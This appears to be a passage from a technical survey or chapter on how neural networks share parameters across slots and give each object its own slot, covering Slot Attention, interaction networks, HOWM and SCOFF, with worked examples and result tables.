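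The full "blackboard" model had 20 overlapping modules, enough for a line of 20 characters, and could recognise any of 92 words starting anywhere on the line. But an N in a given place might be the first letter of one word or the last letter of another. If every N had the same effect on the centre, the display ON would switch on the connections for NO as strongly as those for ON. McClelland therefore gave each letter four detectors, one for each combination of a blank or another letter before and after it. The model's knowledge was then independent of a word's place on the line but still depended on a letter's place in the word, which was necessary to tell ON from NO.

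A modern program doesn't need programmable connections because it can use the same stored numbers for every slot. A brain has separate synapses at each place, and McClelland's scheme is one possible account of how it could share knowledge between them. According to the chapter, however, there was little evidence that individual synapses in the cortex perform the multiplication the scheme relies on.

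### Positions, time steps and sets

Several common kinds of network share parameters, but over different things. A *convolutional network*, long the standard design for images, computes the vector at each image position p from a small neighbourhood:

h_p = σ(Σ_d W_d x_(p+d) + b)

The offset d runs over the neighbours, and the weights W_d are the same at every p. If a ball moves ten pixels to the right, so does the response to it (leaving aside the image borders). A detector trained on balls in one corner therefore works in all the others. Scrambling the pixels would change a convolutional layer's responses, whereas reordering the inputs to the layer with A and B only reorders its responses.

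A *recurrent network* uses the same weights at every time step. Van Steenkiste and colleagues count both convolutional and recurrent networks as slot-based, the first with one slot per image location and the second with one per time step. They point out that both fall short because each slot belongs to a place or a moment and not to an object, so a moving ball passes from slot to slot. In a deep convolutional network, the vectors in the upper layers also mix information from the whole image, so a change to one object alters the vectors everywhere.

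Parameter sharing transfers knowledge only between places that use the same parameters. Elman's recurrent network shared its weights across time steps but not across words, so what it learned about "rose" did not help it with "blicket".

For questions with a single answer about a whole group of objects, Zaheer and colleagues proposed a network of the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ_x φ(x))

"Deep Sets" describes a model in which one network φ processes every member of a set X, and a second network ρ processes the sum of the outputs. The paper proves that every function that ignores the order of the members has this form, provided the members come from a countable collection. In one experiment, such a network was trained to add up sets of at most ten digits and tested on sets of up to 100. It gave the exact total far more often than two kinds of recurrent network that read the digits in sequence. When the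 digits were handwritten images, accuracy fell as the sets grew, because each image added another chance of a misreading. A good classifier misreads about 1% of such images, so the chance of at least one misreading among 50 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, which is close to the error rate in the experiment. Sharing φ's weights across members let the network add larger sets than it was trained on, but it also applied the same small risk of misreading to every member.

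A transformer can also be permutation equivariant. Within a layer, it uses the same weights to compute the query, key and value of every vector. If the vectors change places, the attention shares a_ij move with them, and vector i receives the same blend Σ_j a_ij v_j at its new place. The small network that follows also applies the same weights to every vector. The transformer is equivariant only if the vectors don't encode their positions, but in language models they usually do. Most transformers share weights across positions but not across layers.

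Attention gives each slot its own blend, whereas the layer with A and B gives every slot the same sum s. This sum is a poor summary for colliding balls because it shows, for example, their total velocity but not which of them is about to hit the ball in slot 3.

### Trained on six objects, tested on three, nine and twelve

The physics of a collision concerns two objects at a time, so a natural design shares one function over all pairs. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, built a network with two learned functions. The first, f_R, takes the states of two objects and the properties of their relation, r_ij, and computes the effect of object i on object j. The second, f_O, takes an object's state and the sum of all the effects on it, and predicts what the object does next:

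e_ij = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_ij)

next state of j = f_O(o_j, Σ_i e_ij)

One of the simulated worlds used to train the interaction network had six balls bouncing around a box with four walls. The walls also counted as objects, with a mass so large that nothing could move them. The ten objects form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and a fully connected network would need separate weights for each pair. The interaction network learns a single function, f_R, from all 90. Collisions were rare, with each ball touching something in less than 1% of the time steps.

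Battaglia and colleagues trained the network to predict each ball's velocity one step ahead. The network's mean squared error on new scenes with six balls was 0.0020. A fully connected network scored 0.072, barely better than the 0.074 obtained by assuming constant velocities. When they removed f_R and left only the function for single objects, the error was also 0.074.

They then tested the network on different numbers of objects, and did the same in a second world, where bodies attracted one another by gravity. The table gives the errors next to those of a network trained on the same number of objects as in the test.

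| Test scene | Assume constant velocity | Trained on this number | Trained on six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

With nine balls, the transferred network's error was about twice that of the specialised one, but still about a twentieth of the error from assuming constant velocity. With three bodies, it did better than the network trained on three, perhaps because scenes with six bodies contain more interactions to learn from. These are strong results on handling more objects than in training. However, the network received each object's exact position, velocity and mass, so it did not have to find the objects in an image.

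Chang, Ullman and colleagues (2016) independently developed a similar network in *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics*. The network encodes a ball together with each nearby object, one pair at a time, then adds up the results and predicts the ball's change in velocity. They left appearance out of the input so that a ball's looks could not affect its predicted motion.

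The comparison shows that the shared function's input matters. One alternative network encoded each neighbour separately and summed the results before combining them with the ball whose motion it was predicting. Another, a recurrent network, processed the objects one after another. Both used the same weights for every neighbour, yet neither produced plausible motion. The network that encoded pairs of balls predicted paths that were close to the true ones at first and then slowly drifted away. Whether two balls collide depends on their relative positions, but the first alternative merged the neighbours into one sum before comparing them with the ball.

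### Replacing one object by another

In the cases so far, the same objects changed places or grew in number. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022) studied new combinations of familiar objects in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*. Each scene contains K objects from a library of N. A model trains on some of the possible scenes, which together include every object at least once, and then has to predict what happens in the others.

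Their example takes its name from the puzzle game Rush Hour. The library has N = 4 cars, facing north, south, east and west, and each scene has K = 2 of them. This allows six scenes:

- north and south
- north and east
- north and west
- south and east
- south and west
- east and west

The commands are forward, backward, left and right, relative to the direction the car faces, so a car facing south that receives the command "right" moves west. Training on the first and last scenes would show the model all four cars and leave four new combinations for the test.

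Zhao and colleagues define compositional generalisation as equivariance to the replacement of objects. Let T(s' | s, a) be the probability that a model gives to the next state s' after action a in state s. Let σ now stand for a replacement of library objects, which also changes their commands to match. The model generalises perfectly if

T(σs' | σs, σa) = T(s' | s, a)

for every replacement. Suppose σ exchanges the south-facing and north-facing cars. If the model predicts that the south-facing car will move one square west on "right", it must predict that a north-facing car in the same square will move one square west on "left". The average difference between the two sides of the equation is the *equivariance error*.

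A model with an equivariance error of zero does equally well on a scene and on its counterpart with other objects, but it may do badly on both. A model that always predicts that nothing will move also has an equivariance error of zero, so accuracy still has to come from training.

One way to satisfy the definition exactly is to give the model N slots, one for each object in the library, and share the rule of motion across all of them. The slots are in the same order as the commands, so each object automatically receives its own command. The drawback is that the network computes interactions between N² pairs of slots even when only K objects are present.

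The approach that needs less computation uses only K slots. Each can hold any object, so the model has to match commands to slots. It learns to do this with a form of attention that uses the slots' contents to produce a K × N table of matches. In the example, a scene with the south-facing and east-facing cars has two slots and four possible commands, and the table should assign the right command to each slot. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the shared rule is equivariant over the K slots and the matching is always correct, the whole model is equivariant over the N objects. Their version, HOWM, finds the objects with Slot Attention, a method that makes slots compete for parts of an image.

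The experiments used five objects per scene and larger libraries, in a version of Rush Hour and in a simpler world, Shapes, where all objects respond to the same compass directions. The equivariance error was not a useful measure, because in a deterministic world even small inaccuracies pushed it to its maximum. The experiments instead scored predictions in new scenes by *mean reciprocal rank*. A model gets 1 if the true future state is closer to its prediction than any of the alternatives, 1/2 if it is second closest, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives the average as a percentage for predictions five steps ahead.

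| Model | Shapes, N = 10 | Shapes, N = 20 | Rush Hour, N = 10 | Rush Hour, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N slots, shared rule (exact) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| K slots, learned matching (HOWM) | 84.2 | 75.1 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| K slots, no matching | 43.7 | 32.2 | 29.5 | 13.7 |
| No slots, no shared rule | 55.0 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 45.3 |

The exact model did almost as well on new combinations as on old ones. The model with K slots and no matching also shared its rule across the slots and scored 100% on its training scenes in Shapes, but it had memorised which command moved which object in each scene, which helped little when the combination changed. Sharing the rule is therefore not enough if its inputs arrive in the wrong slots.

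HOWM recovered much of the loss. It scored at least 94% in both worlds when predicting one step ahead, but its errors accumulated over five steps. Zhao and colleagues blame this mainly on the slots, since an object that Slot Attention misses in one frame spoils all the later predictions. With libraries of 10 and 20 objects, Slot Attention was likely to miss objects in a third to a half of the training runs. They used the best runs for the rest of the experiment, so the scores probably overstate how well the method typically performs.

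With a library of 20 objects in Shapes, the exact model needed 8.1 gigabytes of memory and HOWM needed 3.7. With 30 objects, the exact model exceeded the 10-gigabyte limit, while HOWM scored 81.8%. The exact model also shares fewer parameters than it seems to, because it learns a separate image detector for each object in the library. It therefore has no way to handle an object outside the library, even one that behaves like a familiar object.

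### What sharing rules out

An equivariant function cannot give different outputs to two slots that contain the same vector. If slots 1 and 2 match, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so it must leave the output unchanged, and therefore y_1 = y_2. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states the general principle that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetry of its input.

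A network with shared weights gives the same output for any two slots with the same contents. This does little harm when a model predicts the motion of two balls, because they cannot be in the same place and so their slots contain different positions. It matters more when the objects have to do different things. For example, two identical robots may meet head-on in a doorway, each with a slot that contains only its distance from the door and its speed. If these match, the network gives both robots the same command, so they both wait or both advance.

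The same problem arises when a network has to divide an image among its slots. If all the slots start with the same vector and use the same weights, they end up with the same contents, as van Steenkiste and colleagues noted. Giving the slots different starting vectors, such as random ones, allows their contents to differ. But a small difference may not be enough. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that most networks are continuous functions, so similar inputs tend to get similar outputs.

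*Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021) proposes a weaker requirement that allows equal inputs to receive different outputs, in any order. This would let one robot wait while the other goes through.

Position codes can make what a network learns depend on the slot again. A language model has to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", so designers commonly add a position vector p_i to the vector x_i of the word in position i, and the shared weights process x_i + p_i. If the same word moves to position j, they process x_i + p_j, which is a different vector. The network may learn to ignore the difference where it is irrelevant, but sharing weights no longer guarantees this. The network can even learn a rule such as "whatever is in position 1 rebounds", which sharing was supposed to prevent. The same can happen with objects if a slot's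 vector includes its number in the list.

Sharing parameters builds in the assumption that the same rule holds for every slot. In Marcus's copying task, the shared layer cannot learn that the last digit is always 0, even if that is true, because it cannot treat that digit differently from the others. If one ball on the table is made of clay and nothing in its vector indicates this, a shared rule will predict a compromise between bouncing and stopping for every ball.

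A shared rule can often handle different kinds of objects if each object's vector includes the properties that distinguish it. Battaglia and colleagues could use one rule for balls and walls because the input included each object's mass and shape. When objects behave in very different ways, one function has to contain several rules and apply the right one to each object. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by assuming that all their objects belong to a single class. Other designs, such as SCOFF, learn several rules and select among them for each object.

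## How does a network give each object a slot of its own?

The interaction network received each ball's position, velocity and mass as a separate vector, but a camera supplies only a grid of pixels. A network that works from images has to sort those pixels into objects before it can apply a shared rule. If a slot contains half of the red ball and half of the blue one, even a perfect rule for rebounds will predict the motion of an object that doesn't exist.

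*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces the poor generalisation of neural networks largely to the difficulty of giving each object its own slot. People easily pick out a tree, a river or a hole, but it is hard to say what makes each of them one object, and the answer can change with the task. Objects also vary too much for anyone to label examples of every kind, so the network has to find most of them without labels.

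### Four ways to divide the slots

Every design with slots needs a way to assign objects to slots. Greff and colleagues compare four such methods. The table illustrates each with a ball and its code, the vector that stores information about the ball.

| Slots divided by | Typical network | Can a ball change slots and keep its code? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Slot Attention | Yes | Nothing about the slots indicates which object each should take |
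| Order | Recurrent network that attends to one object per step | Yes, if earlier steps don't affect the code | The objects are not all available at once |
| Image region | Convolutional network | Yes, but it has to change slots whenever it moves far enough | The network can lose track of which ball is which |
| Category | Capsule network | No, because the slot is part of the description | Two objects of one category cannot both have a slot |

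Slots divided by category would be a poor choice for the table, where both objects are balls. They also tie an object's identity to its appearance. Greff and colleagues mention the fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog. He would have to leave the slot for princes even though he is still the same individual.

If a network handles one object per step, it can always add a slot by taking another step. But to apply a rule for collisions, it needs information about two balls at once, so it has to store the earlier slots and look them up again.

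Instance slots are the most general kind because any slot can hold any object in the same format, so they suit a rule that treats all slots alike. However, it is difficult to get identical slots to hold different objects.

### Slot Attention, step by step

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced what became the standard method for filling instance slots. A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors x_1, …, x_N, each describing a small patch and its position. Slot Attention then divides these among K slots s_1, …, s_K:

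1. It draws a random starting vector for each slot. All the slots use the same bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns.

2. It compares every patch i with every slot j, using a learned key k for the patch and a learned query q for the slot, and turns the results into shares:

   M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D

   a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

   Here D is the length of the keys and queries, and l runs over the slots.

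3. For each slot it averages the patches' values v, weighted by the slot's shares:

   u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij

4. It updates each slot with a small recurrent network, the same for all slots, which blends the old vector with the new average:

   s_j ← GRU(s_j, u_j)

5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually three times in all.

The second step differs from ordinary attention only in that Slot Attention makes the shares of each patch add up to one. If one slot takes more of a patch, the others get less, which is what researchers mean when they say that slots compete. In ordinary attention, the shares that each receiver draws add up to one, so two slots could both draw entirely on the same patch. When Locatello and colleagues switched back to the ordinary arrangement, the results became much worse.

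A small example shows how the slots move apart. Suppose an image has three patches, two from the red ball and one from the blue ball. Each patch's vector lists its amounts of red and blue, so the red patches are (3, 0) and the blue patch is (0, 3). The two slots happen to start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the keys, queries and values are the vectors themselves, there is no division by √D, and each slot's new average replaces its old vector.

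In the first round, slot 1 matches a red patch with a score of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and slot 2 with 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Slot 1's share of that patch is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1.2) = 0.646. By the same calculation, its share of the blue patch is 0.354. The red part of its new vector is therefore

(0.646 × 3 + 0.646 × 3) / (0.646 + 0.646 + 0.354) = 2.35

| Round | Slot 1's share of each red patch | Slot 1's share of the blue patch | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards |
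|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | (2.35, 0.65) | (1.57, 1.43) |
| 2 | 91% | 9% | (2.86, 0.14) | (0.48, 2.52) |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | (3.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 3.00) |

Slot 1 began slightly redder than slot 2, so it took more of the red patches, which made it redder still. After three rounds, each slot held one ball. If the starting vectors had been swapped, each ball would have ended up in the other slot with the same code.

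This simplified version is a form of *soft k-means*, an older method for sorting data into clusters. Locatello and colleagues tested a similar simplification on computer-generated images of up to six solid shapes. Leaving out the background, they scored how well the network's grouping of pixels into objects matched the true grouping, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The simplified version scored 75.5% and the full method 98.8%. A fully connected network that produced its slots in a fixed order scored 60.4%.

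The network was not given the locations of the objects. A decoder drew each slot as a separate picture with a mask, then combined the pictures into one image. Training reduced the difference between that image and the original. Each slot can hold only limited information, so it is efficient to give it pixels that belong together, and in these images those were usually the pixels of one object. But nothing in Slot Attention defines an object. It can equally well group pixels by colour or region, and on a dataset of simple block shapes, one training run in five divided the images into stripes.

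### Breaking ties

If both slots in the example start at (0.5, 0.5), each takes half of every patch. Both then average two red patches and one blue one, and become (2, 1). In every later round, the two slots still match each patch equally well, so both stay at (2, 1). *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* describes the result for a picture of two cats. Two identical slots that match cats both receive the average of the cats' positions, where there may be no cat.

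Random starting vectors break the tie if they differ enough. In the example, a very small gap between the slots grows about fourfold in each round, so a starting gap of 0.001 would reach only about 0.06 after three rounds, and both slots would still hold nearly the same mixture. Too much randomness makes the results unreliable. The designer therefore has to find a suitable amount, which Locatello and colleagues did by letting training set it.

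Another way to make the slots differ is to learn a separate starting distribution for each one. Locatello and colleagues found that this made the network worse at discovering objects, although it helped slightly when they trained the network with labels. Learning separate distributions also fixes the number of slots. With one shared distribution, the network can add slots by drawing more starting vectors, so the researchers could train it with seven slots and test it with eleven.

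Slots can also become alike later. In a video with two objects and five slots, the three unused slots may converge on nearly the same vector. If two new objects then enter the scene, these slots tend to respond to them in the same way, and at best all three represent the same new object.

*Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* proposes a remedy called MESH. Before computing the shares, the program adds tiny random noise to the matching scores and adjusts them in a few steps so that each patch goes more decisively to one slot. Where two slots are nearly identical, these steps amplify the noise until the slots take different patches, so the slots can even start out the same. In one test the network saw two widely separated frames of a video, often with several new objects in the later frame. MESH raised the proportion of objects that the same slot captured correctly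 in both frames from 13% to 55%. All the tests used synthetic data, so they don't show how well MESH works on photographs.

### Two objects that look the same

The network must also separate objects that look alike. How a patch is divided among the slots depends only on the patch's vector and the slots. If two red balls produced exactly the same patch vectors, every slot would take the same share of both, and no choice of starting vectors for the slots could separate them. Slot Attention avoids this by including each patch's position in its vector. When Locatello and colleagues removed the position, the network became clearly worse at finding objects. With position included, it scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of the solid shapes, so it did not need colour to separate them.

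The method has more trouble when similar objects overlap. It scored 91.3% on images of flat, overlapping coloured shapes, but 69.4% on a version with white shapes on black. The two tests also used different numbers of slots, so colour may not account for the whole difference.

Most recent methods for photographs take their patch vectors from DINO, a large network trained on unlabelled images. DINO gives similar vectors to things of the same kind, which helps to group all the patches of a dog in one slot but can also put two dogs in the same slot. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, found that a leading method for video put different people into the same slot in different frames.

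Part of the trouble may come from using only DINO's last layer. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) runs Slot Attention on several layers and fuses the resulting slots. In one photograph, Slot Attention on a middle layer put a person and a dog into one slot. On later layers it separated them but included some of the background. The fused slots gave each a cleaner outline.

### More slots than objects

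A designer usually has to choose the number of slots before knowing how many objects an image will contain. If there are too few, some slots have to hold several objects. Locatello and colleagues found that extra slots did little harm in simple scenes, where the network left them empty except for some of the plain background. In real scenes, the background can take up several slots. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) describes a robot's view of a table, split into 196 patches that were divided among seven slots. One slot took 122 patches of the table, while smaller ones held the cube, the goal marker and the robot's arm.

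Spare slots can also split an object. A person's head, torso and arm look different from one another, and three slots can describe them more accurately than one. Moon and colleagues point out that training rewards this split because it measures only how well the slots reconstruct the image. Competition between slots doesn't prevent it either. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) notes that slots compete for each patch separately, so several can claim the same object. Two slots could each take a half share of every patch of the red ball, and the shares would still add up to one.

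Splitting undermines the shared rule. If one ball occupies two slots, the rule for collisions may treat it as two balls that are touching.

Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge such slots. For every pair of slots, with shares p_n and q_n of patch n, they compute an overlap score:

overlap = Σ_n p_n q_n / Σ_n (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

The method merges the pair of slots with the highest score by taking a weighted average of their two vectors, with more weight on the slot that covers more of the image. It then recomputes the scores and repeats until no pair scores above a threshold set from the scores seen during training. On a synthetic dataset with crowded scenes, the method started with 25 slots and made about eight merges per image.

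To measure the effect of merging slots, Chatzisavvas and colleagues found the slot that best covered each object and averaged the overlap between the slot's outline and the object's. Merging during training raised this average from 44.0% to 47.8% on a standard set of photographs. It also raised a related score, which counted all objects of one class together, from 51.2% to 55.3%. Switching off the redundant slots instead left that score at 51.2%, so the gain came from combining their contents.

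Merging based on overlap fails when two slots cover separate parts of the same object. Two slots that share every patch of a ball equally have an overlap of 1/3, but if one slot covers a person's head and another covers the torso, with no patches in common, their overlap is zero and the method doesn't merge them. The method can also wrongly merge the slots of two similar objects that are close together, because those slots may overlap.

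Moon and colleagues try to prevent splits. They begin training with two slots, which have to cover large parts of the scene, and add more where the reconstruction is poor. On real videos, this reduced the average number of slots per detected object from 1.38 to 1.26. It also raised their main score from 38.0 to 44.8, but Chatzisavvas and colleagues decline to use that score because it favours methods that lump objects together. Lumping doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, though, because the average number of objects per slot fell slightly. The proportion of objects that some slot covered reasonably well also rose, from 24.9% to 30.3%, which still left more than two thirds without a good slot.

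Other remedies reassign or remove spare slots. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) penalises redundant slots during training so that they move to parts of the scene that no slot represents yet. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) deletes slots that attend to almost nothing, which also saves computation in the later stages.

A slot that holds exactly one object may still mix that object's properties together. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) argue in *Neural Systematic Binder* that an ordinary slot stores colour, shape and position in a single entangled vector, so a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape can produce a vector unlike any in training. They build each slot from separate blocks and train the network so that each block comes to hold one property.

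### Binding by multiplication

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to store several objects in one set of units without reserving particular units for each. He called an object's content a *filler* and its place in a structure a *role*. For the balls, the roles could be "striking" and "being struck". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the operation he used to combine them, the *tensor product*, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a matrix. The sum of the matrices for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole scene.

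Let the red ball be the filler (2, 1) and the blue ball (0, 3). Let the role of striking be (1, 0) and that of being struck (1, 1). If the red ball strikes the blue one, the two products and their sum are:

| | Red ball × striking | Blue ball × being struck | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom row | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |

If the blue ball strikes the red one instead, the rows of the sum are (2, 2) and (4, 1), so the two collisions have different representations. Adding the fillers without roles would give (2, 4) in both cases.

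To retrieve the ball that is striking, the network multiplies the matrix by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role of striking and 0 with the other role, here (1, −1). The top row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2 and the bottom row gives 4 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 1, which recovers the red ball, (2, 1). This *unbinding* is exact if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, a recovered filler can contain some of another, although the results may still be accurate enough to use.

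Greff and colleagues note that slots are a special case of tensor products. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler has its own column, and the columns are the slots. More general roles can express structure, since similar roles can have similar vectors, and can also express uncertainty about which object a feature belongs to. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis that trained networks already store information as tensor products, and reports evidence that tensor products can approximate the networks' internal vectors.

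The scheme requires fillers that are already separate, so it does not replace the sorting that Slot Attention performs. It also saves no space if retrieval must be exact. Eight independent roles need vectors of at least eight numbers, so with fillers of 16 numbers the matrix has at least 128 entries, which is as many as eight slots of 16 numbers contain. The network must also unbind each object before applying a shared rule to it, whereas it can apply the rule to a slot directly.

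The number of units needed rises steeply when a filler is itself a structure, as in "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", because each level of nesting multiplies it again. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), Marcus estimated that five levels would take about ten million units, which he called "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

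## How can one learned rule serve many instances at once?

One rule shared by every slot is enough if all the objects behave alike, but some objects behave differently from others, and a single object can change its behaviour from moment to moment. In *Object Files and Schemata*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) proposed SCOFF ("schema / object-file factorization"), a network that learns several rules and selects one for each object at each time step.

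### Three ghosts and two rules

The main example for SCOFF is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze but run away while they are scared. SCOFF gives each ghost an *object file*, which stores its current state, such as its position and velocity. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to the short-term memory that keeps track of an object as it moves. A *schema* is a set of weights that determines how such a state changes. All the ghosts share two schemata, one for normal ghosts and one for scared ghosts.

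Suppose Pac-Man is in cell 10 of a long corridor with three ghosts, one of them scared:

| Object file | Ghost's cell | Schema | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Normal | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | Scared | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | Normal | 14 |

The normal schema moves the first ghost to the right and the third to the left, because each file supplies a different position. When the second ghost recovers, its file keeps its contents and switches to the normal schema. Similarly, in object-oriented programming, each object has its own variables, but all objects of a class run the same code.

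### One time step

A convolutional network first turns the video frame into a vector for each image position p, with a code for the position attached. SCOFF then updates the state h_k of every file k in four steps:

1. The files compete for the image. SCOFF computes a query from each file's previous state and matches it with the key of each image position. As in Slot Attention, the shares s_kp of each position add up to one across the files. File k receives the blend

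   z_k = Σ_p s_kp v_p

2. SCOFF computes a trial update of each file with every schema. Schema j is a set of weights θ_j for a small recurrent network:

   trial_kj = GRU(z_k, h_k; θ_j)

3. It selects one trial per file. The file's previous state supplies a query, each trial result supplies a key, and the best match becomes the file's new state. During training, a little random noise in the scores varies the choice.

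4. The files exchange information. Through another round of attention, each file adds a blend of the other files' contents to its own state. A ghost's file can obtain Pac-Man's position this way.

The third step makes an all-or-nothing choice, which has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Training therefore uses the hard choice to make predictions and a softened version to compute gradients, so the schemata that were not chosen also receive some training.

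The files in SCOFF share every weight, including those in the schemata and those that compute queries, keys and values, so whatever a schema learns from one ghost is available to the others. If two ghosts swap files, their results are also swapped but otherwise unchanged, apart from the random noise. The order of the schemata does not matter either, because SCOFF selects a schema by the result of its trial update.

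As with simpler forms of sharing, this guarantees only that a learned rule can be applied in any slot. SCOFF could still learn separate schemas for red and blue balls, and predict a rebound only for the red ones.

### Modules with fixed rules

SCOFF developed from an earlier design that ties each rule to a single module. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) divides a recurrent network into several modules, each with its own state and weights. At every time step the modules compete for the input, and only those that match it best update their states. These active modules then read from all the others through attention.

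A module in this design can read whichever part of the input matches its query, so its rule can apply to different objects at different times. The rule cannot easily apply to several objects at once, because each module holds one rule and one state. Three normal ghosts would need three modules, and each would have to learn separately how normal ghosts move. If a ghost became scared, its module would need to have learned both normal and scared behaviour, or another module would have to take over. With eight object files and four schemata, SCOFF stores four sets of update weights, while the older design would store eight.

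The older design still generalised better than an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network that keeps everything in a single state. In one test, the networks had to remember a short sequence of characters through a long run of blanks. After training with 50 blanks, the independent mechanisms made no measurable error with 200, while the LSTM's performance dropped sharply. They also predicted scenes of six to eight bouncing balls better than the LSTM after training on scenes of four, and vice versa.

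### What the SCOFF experiments tested

Goyal and colleagues first tested SCOFF on videos of a single ball that accelerated, moved steadily or wandered at random. The model had one object file and three schemata. After about five frames it settled on a schema, and each schema corresponded to one kind of motion. Training can therefore separate rules of motion, but a test with one ball cannot show whether several instances can use the same rule.

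The bouncing-ball scenes did have several instances. Some had four balls, some had six to eight, and some had three that passed behind a screen. SCOFF predicted the next 10 and 30 frames more accurately than an ordinary recurrent network and the independent mechanisms, and its advantage grew with the number of balls and the length of the prediction. Given ten schemata for the scenes with six to eight balls, it used only four. But the researchers trained and tested each model on the same kind of scene, so these results don't show generalisation to a new arrangement.

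The adding task came closer to that. Each network read a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and had to add up the marked ones. The training sequences had 50 numbers with two or four marked, while the test sequences had 200 with between two and ten marked.

| Numbers to add | LSTM | Independent mechanisms | SCOFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.873 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 1.679 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 2.033 | 0.0045 | 0.0030 |
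| 8 | 4.887 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 11.36 | 0.890 | 0.054 |

The LSTM already failed with two numbers (first row), a count it had practised, so the longer sequences alone were enough to make it fail. Its failure with ten (last row) is therefore weak evidence that the extra numbers were the problem. If these are mean squared errors, as is usual for this task, always answering half the count of marked numbers would give an error of 0.17 for two numbers and 0.83 for ten. The LSTM did worse than that throughout. The independent mechanisms were accurate up to five numbers but no better than this guess at ten, where SCOFF was still accurate. That comparison is the paper's best evidence that shared rules help a network handle more items than it saw in training.

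In the maze experiment, an agent had to find an object, such as a key, in a grid of rooms. It was trained in rooms of 6 × 6 squares and tested in rooms of 10 × 10. SCOFF succeeded in 82% of trials and an ordinary recurrent network in 56%. A larger version of the ordinary network, with as many weights as SCOFF, succeeded in 74%, so size may account for 18 of the 26 points of difference. SCOFF had only one object file here, so the experiment could not test whether one rule served several instances.

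The last experiment used the IntPhys benchmark, in which balls roll behind a wall. The models trained on realistic videos and then had to tell realistic from impossible ones. The table gives their error rates; guessing would give about 0.5.

| Impossible event | Benchmark's own model | Relational memory network | SCOFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball disappears | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Ball changes shape | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
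| Ball jumps to another place | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

SCOFF did best on all three but was still wrong in more than a third of cases. The benchmark measures how well a model tracks hidden objects, and the impossible videos show objects breaking the rules of motion rather than following them in new arrangements.

Goyal and colleagues argued for SCOFF on the grounds that an ordinary network can predict one enemy's path in a video game correctly and another's incorrectly. None of their experiments directly tests whether SCOFF avoids this problem, by training a model on one ball's rebounds and testing it on another's, so the claim that SCOFF applies a rule to any instance rests mainly on the model's design.

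### Rules for pairs, and newer world models

A collision involves two objects, but SCOFF selects a schema for one file at a time and lets the files interact only afterwards. In *Neural Production Systems*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2021) made the interaction part of the rule. For each slot, their network selects a rule and then one other slot for the rule to take into account. Each rule has its own small network, which receives both slots and changes the first. A "null" rule leaves a slot unchanged, which suits a ball that is touching nothing. In a simple test with four operations that shifted or rotated images of digits, the network learned a separate rule for each operation and used the right one in all 20,000 cases.

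A rule that takes only two slots as input can miss an event that depends on three. In *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms*, Nguyen, Mansouri and colleagues (2023) added a short summary of all the slots, which helps to select the rule and also serves as its input. They tested the method on PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles built from several templates, in which the player places a red object so that a green one ends up touching a blue or purple one. The test covered new arrangements, including new puzzles from familiar templates and puzzles from templates absent from training.

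| Model | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable mechanisms | 82.9 | 57.4 |
| Switch Transformer | 78.3 | 48.4 |
| Neural production system | 80.5 | 42.6 |
| SlotFormer (one transformer for all slots) | 76.4 | 42.5 |

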